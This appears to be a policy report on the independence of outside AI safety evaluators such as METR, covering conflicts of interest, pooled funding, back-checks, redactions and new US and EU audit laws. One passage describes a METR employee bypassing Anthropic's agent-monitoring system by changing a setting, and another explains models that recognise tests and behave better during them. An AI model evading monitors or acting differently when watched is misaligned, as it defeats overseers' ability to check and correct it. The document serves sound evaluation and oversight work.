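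But friendships can still bias evaluators, even when experts are scarce. Many of the ties involve particular people, so METR can sometimes deal with them by keeping a member of staff off an assessment. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. This seems a good idea, because checking who has lived with whom requires no knowledge of AI, and METR would no longer be the only judge of its own independence.

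### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face came before the November agreements and shows how the need for access can affect a report. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research were meant to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

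There was far more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More time or staff would have let them check more of the analysis themselves.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said that the report left out nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they disclosed that their drafting, editing and redactions were also influenced by a desire not to deter developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents.

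That is an unusually frank account of pressure on an evaluator who receives no fee. The reasoning is public-spirited, since the public could end up knowing less if a harsh report led every other developer to keep outsiders away. But it also applies to every report METR will write. Bank examiners who overlook a small fault to keep information flowing reason the same way, though unlike METR they have a legal right to come back.

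Evaluators may soften the tone of a report without changing any facts. A reader who sees only the final version can't tell whether "a serious failure" in the draft became "an area for improvement". Publishing the draft sent to the developer alongside the final report, with secrets removed from both, would show these changes, but it could make developers more reluctant to comment frankly.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

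METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own reports. In March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the report's argument and the redactions for the public version. An outsider who has read both versions can tell the public whether the redacted parts matter.

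In May, METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's February risk report that relied on a survey of 16 employees did not adequately support its conclusion. On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR published a review of the section on misalignment in the August risk report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

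This is reasonable evidence that METR will criticise a company that hosts it. However, the review criticised Anthropic's reasoning while accepting its conclusion. A company can tolerate that more easily than a call to withdraw a model, which METR has not yet had to publish about Anthropic.

METR has had less freedom in its pre-release tests of new models. On 22 September, after Amodei's pledge, it published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR disclosed that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. The right to approve the final text prevents a company from inserting a false statement, but it doesn't settle what happens when the company wants a true statement removed.

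### The assessment with the missing evidence

On 5 November METR published its most ambitious assessment of Anthropic so far, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviews with employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but was also very uncertain about this.

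Readers could check little of this, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

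Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse.

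This is a serious argument, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help anyone trying to do it. But the argument also gives Anthropic a public-interest reason to hide the information it would most like to keep from competitors. Outsiders can't tell the two motives apart without seeing the evidence.

McCandlish also said that this assessment began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so the redactions do not show how Anthropic will use its narrower powers under the October terms. Those terms cover some details of a model's architecture, and much may depend on whether Anthropic counts the causes of faster research among them.

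The finding could also have helped Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, because faster progress might attract investors even if it alarmed regulators. The arrangement would face a much harder test if evaluators found a profitable model too dangerous to sell.

METR did what it could within the terms by publishing a table of the important evidence, marked to show what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but not which conclusions it supports. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts, who could not see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

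## Which protections carry over to AI safety evaluation

Most of the protections that work in courts, banks and factories depend on conditions that AI evaluators lack. A few dozen organisations evaluate AI safety, developers can end their access, and researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. Charnock and colleagues focus on embedded assessment and set out what each protection would cost. Some contributors to the auditing paper work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the practical problems well but would also gain from a bigger market for audits.

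### A common fund that chooses and pays

Random assignment worked in Gujarat because plants had to accept the auditor they got, and many firms could take the same measurements. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose something similar for AI in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading company would pay a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, into a common fund. The fund would define who qualified as an assessor and which methods they could use, and it would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

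When Koivula and Tlaie wrote, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million into the fund. They compare this with what large listed American companies pay for financial audits. The fund would grow as companies built more.

The plan's main weakness is that companies would join voluntarily. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. A large contributor could pressure the fund by threatening to leave. A compulsory levy would prevent this.

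Random assignment also does little to protect independence if only two organisations can do the evaluation. An expert on dangerous viruses may be unable to test whether a model can hack a bank. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form consortia or hire specialists as subcontractors. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

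Paying evaluators from a pooled fund would not compel developers to give them access. METR takes no fees from AI companies and depends on them mainly for access, so a pooled fund would not change that dependence.

### An evaluator with one large client

Evaluators that depend on fees have more to gain from a pool. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from one developer. That contract leaves $1 million a year after costs, and the evaluator hopes to keep it for three more years. Its staff find a serious fault in the developer's new model, and they think an honest report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points. In the earlier model of softening, the gain *B* is therefore half of $3 million, or $1.5 million.

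If someone exposes a softened report, the other clients will stay away for two years. They bring in $6 million a year, which leaves $1.5 million after costs, so the lost profit *L* is $3 million. Few outsiders can see the evidence, so suppose the chance of exposure, *p*, is 10%.

With pooled funding, the developer no longer controls the contract, but it can still offer the evaluator's staff jobs, quick answers and early access to models for their own research. These might be worth $500,000.

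Back-checks raise *p*. If the evaluator has to alter three test results to hide the fault, and a second evaluator repeats a random fifth of the tests, the chance that the repeats cover at least one altered result is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The second evaluator would attribute some of the discrepancies to chance, so *p* might be 40%.

| Arrangement | *B* | *p* | *p* × *L* | Average net gain from softening |
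|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $1.5 million | 0.1 | $0.3 million | $1.2 million |
| Pooled funding only | $0.5 million | 0.1 | $0.3 million | $0.2 million |
| Back-checks only | $1.5 million | 0.4 | $1.2 million | $0.3 million |
| Both | $0.5 million | 0.4 | $1.2 million | −$0.7 million |

With these numbers, neither change is enough alone. Without the pool, evaluators benefit from softening until *p* reaches 50%, which would require very many back-checks. The pool lowers that threshold to about 17%.

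The evaluator could also find more clients. If the same developer paid only 10% of the evaluator's income, *B* would fall to $375,000 and *L* would rise to $4.5 million. The evaluator would then lose $75,000 on average by softening, even with *p* at 10% and no pool. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so few evaluators could spread their income this widely without donors or other kinds of work. The calculation assumes that the other clients want an honest evaluator. If they are developers who would welcome a lenient report, the evaluator may lose very little if exposed.

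### Testing a saved model again

In Gujarat, the back-checkers had to follow the auditors within a couple of weeks because a plant's emissions change. A saved copy of an AI model stays the same, so a second evaluator can give it the same test a year later. This is an advantage over most fields that already use back-checks. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers can let evaluators test saved versions remotely at fairly low cost, without delaying training or a release.

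The developer would have to keep the copy of the model and prove that it was the right one. It could do this by recording a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's files. The first evaluator would have to record the prompts, the settings and the tools that the model could use.

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the two evaluators should compare rates rather than single answers. Suppose the first finds deception in 20 of 1,000 conversations and the second finds it in 40. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. If they had found two and four cases in 100 conversations each, chance could easily explain the gap.

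An assessment of the company around the model is harder to repeat than a test of the model itself. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, which then bypassed the monitoring. METR also found a bug that left some agents' subagents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. The quick fix was good for safety, but a second evaluator who arrived the next week could not have seen the bug. Back-checks on such findings depend on old logs and old copies of the code, which the developer controls.

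### Models that recognise a test

Two honest evaluators can also make the same mistake. A model may recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. Suppose a model deceives users in 5% of real conversations, but recognises 60% of test conversations and behaves perfectly in those. An evaluator will find deception in only 2% of tests. A back-checker will find the same, and their agreement will make the wrong figure look more reliable. Independence rules cannot correct this error, because neither evaluator has distorted the finding.

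Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

The AI equivalent of a road test is looking at what models do in ordinary use. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators sample records of real activity, check how well the company's monitoring catches deception, and test versions of the model saved at different points in training. If a bad behavior grows for weeks and then suddenly disappears, the model may have improved, or it may have learned when to hide it. Evaluators need deep access to do this, so protections that secure access help indirectly.

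### Who should judge the evaluators

American agencies are not allowed to rate their administrative law judges, but the judges follow settled procedures and courts can correct their mistakes. AI evaluators have much less to guide them, so even an unbiased one can easily make mistakes. A complete ban on rating these evaluators would block the quality checks that their new methods need.

The part of the ban worth copying is its rule that people with a stake in a finding may not decide the evaluator's future. A developer could still point out factual errors before publication and publish a reply. But it should not read a review and then decide whether the reviewer gets better access, as Anthropic may do with SecureBio. It could instead publish its conditions for access beforehand, such as how well an evaluator must protect secrets, and let someone else judge whether the evaluator meets them.

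Brundage and colleagues propose a body that could do this, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. This non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They also ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund studies of audit quality. If the companies paid voluntarily, they could gain influence over the people who judge the auditors, so a compulsory levy would be safer here too.

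The body should check a random sample of all reports. Concentrating on those that delayed a launch would repeat the Social Security Administration's mistake of focusing its reviews on judges who often granted benefits. Finding reviewers may be harder, since most of the experts already work for an evaluator or a developer.

### Rotation and cooling-off when experts are scarce

When a bank examiner in New York moves to another bank, a colleague can take over, but it is not clear who could replace METR if it had to leave Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues accept that rotation reduces the familiarity threat, but warn that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems and that evaluators may not have enough staff. Rotation also creates a risk of leaks, because someone who moves from one developer to its rival could reveal what they learned at the first.

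Where rotation isn't feasible, Charnock et al. suggest that the embedded team's colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review its findings. These reviewers would have fewer friends at the developer, but their organisation would still want to keep its access, so a reviewer from another organisation would be more independent. An evaluation organisation could also keep working with the developer but rotate the individuals it assigns, as audit firms do with their lead partners.

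The same shortage complicates cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues want them both for evaluators who join the industry and for industry staff who become evaluators. Charnock and colleagues also consider a wait before an evaluator joins one of the developer's competitors, which would mainly protect trade secrets. They acknowledge that these limits could make evaluators harder to recruit.

A broader rule can leave far fewer evaluators. Suppose 30 people can carry out an assessment, and 18 of them recently worked for one of three developers, six at each. A rule against anyone with a recent job in the industry leaves 12. A rule that only stops people from assessing their own former employer leaves 24 for each developer. Charnock and colleagues think a blanket exclusion of people with ties to developers would be impractical and undesirable, and put more weight on disclosing and managing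 each conflict. That can work if managing a conflict means taking the person off the assessment.

A year's wait also does little to change the interest of an evaluator who still owns the developer's shares. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their shares for some time. The shares could also make the evaluator too harsh on a rival, since a damaging report about the rival might raise their value. The cleanest rule would bar shareholders from evaluating either company until they have sold, but it would further shrink the pool of evaluators.

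### Access that the developer can end

Tenure protects judges because litigants can't stop them from hearing a case. An AI evaluator could have a job for life and still be unable to work if the developer cut off access to its systems. Access is therefore the protection evaluators need most, and they have to rely on contracts for it until a law guarantees it.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators see what the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see. If an evaluator asks for more, the developer should agree unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues also want assessment to be continuous, partly because a developer that can choose the date may invite evaluators only when it expects a good result. The developer could also promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope,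 and the contract should preserve evaluators' rights as whistleblowers.

A contract could fix a minimum term and oblige the developer to explain publicly why it ended one early. But the developer can still refuse to sign another contract. Companies that invite evaluators also take risks that more secretive ones avoid. Charnock and colleagues give the example of the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A law that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of keeping evaluators out.

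Until then, readers need to know how much access lies behind a finding. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell them:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- **Level 2** requires more secret information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
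- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. Auditors at these levels would take very little on trust, and at level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company.

Even level 4 concerns deception by the company, but a model can deceive an honest company. The levels also describe how much confidence an audit can justify if the auditor is honest, so readers would still need to know who chose and paid the auditor.

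Unlike a judge, an AI evaluator can't issue orders. Charnock and colleagues propose making a named senior employee accountable for the developer's response to each finding, and sending serious or unresolved problems to the board. They would also let the evaluator go to a government body in exceptional cases, but accept that companies may not agree to this while assessments are voluntary.

### Publishing when the evidence is secret

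The Pentagon's testing director can leave military secrets out of a public report because Congress receives the restricted version. At an AI company, the evidence may itself be a trade secret, as it was in METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and perhaps no outside reader can see all of it.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Developers would then publish which recommendations they accept, with a timetable and reasons for any they reject. Even readers who can't see the evidence could then check the next quarter whether the developer had done what it promised.

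A more cautious option is an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings as long as the public learns that the assessment took place, when and why. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. But suppose a developer hosts ten assessments and blocks the reports from the two that find serious faults. The public would see eight reassuring reports and learn only when and why the other two assessments took place. Readers might guess what happened, but the developer could say that the blocked reports contained too many secrets. Charnock and colleagues discuss the clause but recommend that developers not be able to block findings.

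The best substitute for publishing a full report is to give it to another reader who has the power to act on it. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the complete report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A regulator has less reason than a board to protect the company's share price, and it could judge whether a redaction hides a trade secret or just something embarrassing. It would also have to keep the redacted material confidential, since a leak could help a rival or a criminal.

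### What the law requires

None of the current laws or bills gives the choice of a developer's regular evaluator to a third party.

| Law or code | Status in December 2026 | Who must have an outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Enforcement of the underlying law began in August 2026 | Companies that sign the code, in certain cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
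| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody, because SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 regulates the auditors |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill in committee in the House of Representatives | Large frontier developers |

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. A company can also comply with the underlying AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

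European officials are still working out what "independent" should mean. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively scheduled for 15 July, on how independent outside evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees AI models, wanted the experts' advice for future requirements.

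The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, which could serve as a back-check on the evaluator that the company hired. A separate panel of 60 experts can alert the AI Office to serious risks, according to the European Commission.

Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor J. B. Pritzker signed the law in July, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

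Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, and its report must list any conflicts of interest among its staff. The auditor would therefore have to disclose that an employee owned shares in the developer, but the law does not expressly exclude that employee from the audit.

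These rules do little about the evaluator with the 40% client. The developer still chooses the evaluator, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. *B* is still $1.5 million, even though no payment depends on the result.

The Illinois audit also has a narrow purpose. It checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mainly means publishing a safety framework and following it. The developer writes the framework and can make compliance easier by keeping it modest, much as a World Bank project can earn a good rating by having modest objectives.

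The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, so the developer and its auditor may be the only ones able to check the justification.

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It creates a voluntary system in which a state agency oversees independent verification organisations that assess AI models. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney says the law takes effect on 1 January.

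Its companion, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, CIO Dive reports. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or personal interest would probably impair their objectivity. The summary mentions no waiting period, so an auditor could apparently seek a job at the company the day after the audit ends. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements.

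The federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes furthest. It would require large frontier developers to have a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need continuing assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, an organisation would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and report its funding sources.

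The developer would still choose among the licensed organisations, but several other protections from older fields appear in the bill:

- **Simultaneous reports.** The assessor sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.
- **Repeat assessments.** The government can order another assessment to reproduce or validate a finding. The bill doesn't expressly say that a different organisation must carry it out.
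- **Review of redactions.** Officials can see the full report and decide whether a redaction is too broad.
- **Legal access.** A developer that refuses necessary access faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each day.
- **Emergency referral.** An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can restrict or suspend the model.
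- **Outside scrutiny.** GAO reports every year on how independent the assessors are.

The penalties for assessors could make them too harsh. An organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. A cautious assessor might therefore report every conceivable weakness. The bill also protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. This would encourage more organisations to apply, but losing the licence would then be the main penalty for careless work.

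Licensing also gives the government power over evaluators. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who grants and revokes licences, and an administration that wanted faster AI development could press that official to get rid of strict assessors. A strict test of independence might delay the whole system even sooner if it left too few qualified organisations, because the biggest developers would not need continuing assessment until a year after the first licence went to an organisation with the capacity to assess one of them.

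The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026) describes the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of rules, so the bill could affect the Illinois law before the first audit there. Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with members of both parties. It went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
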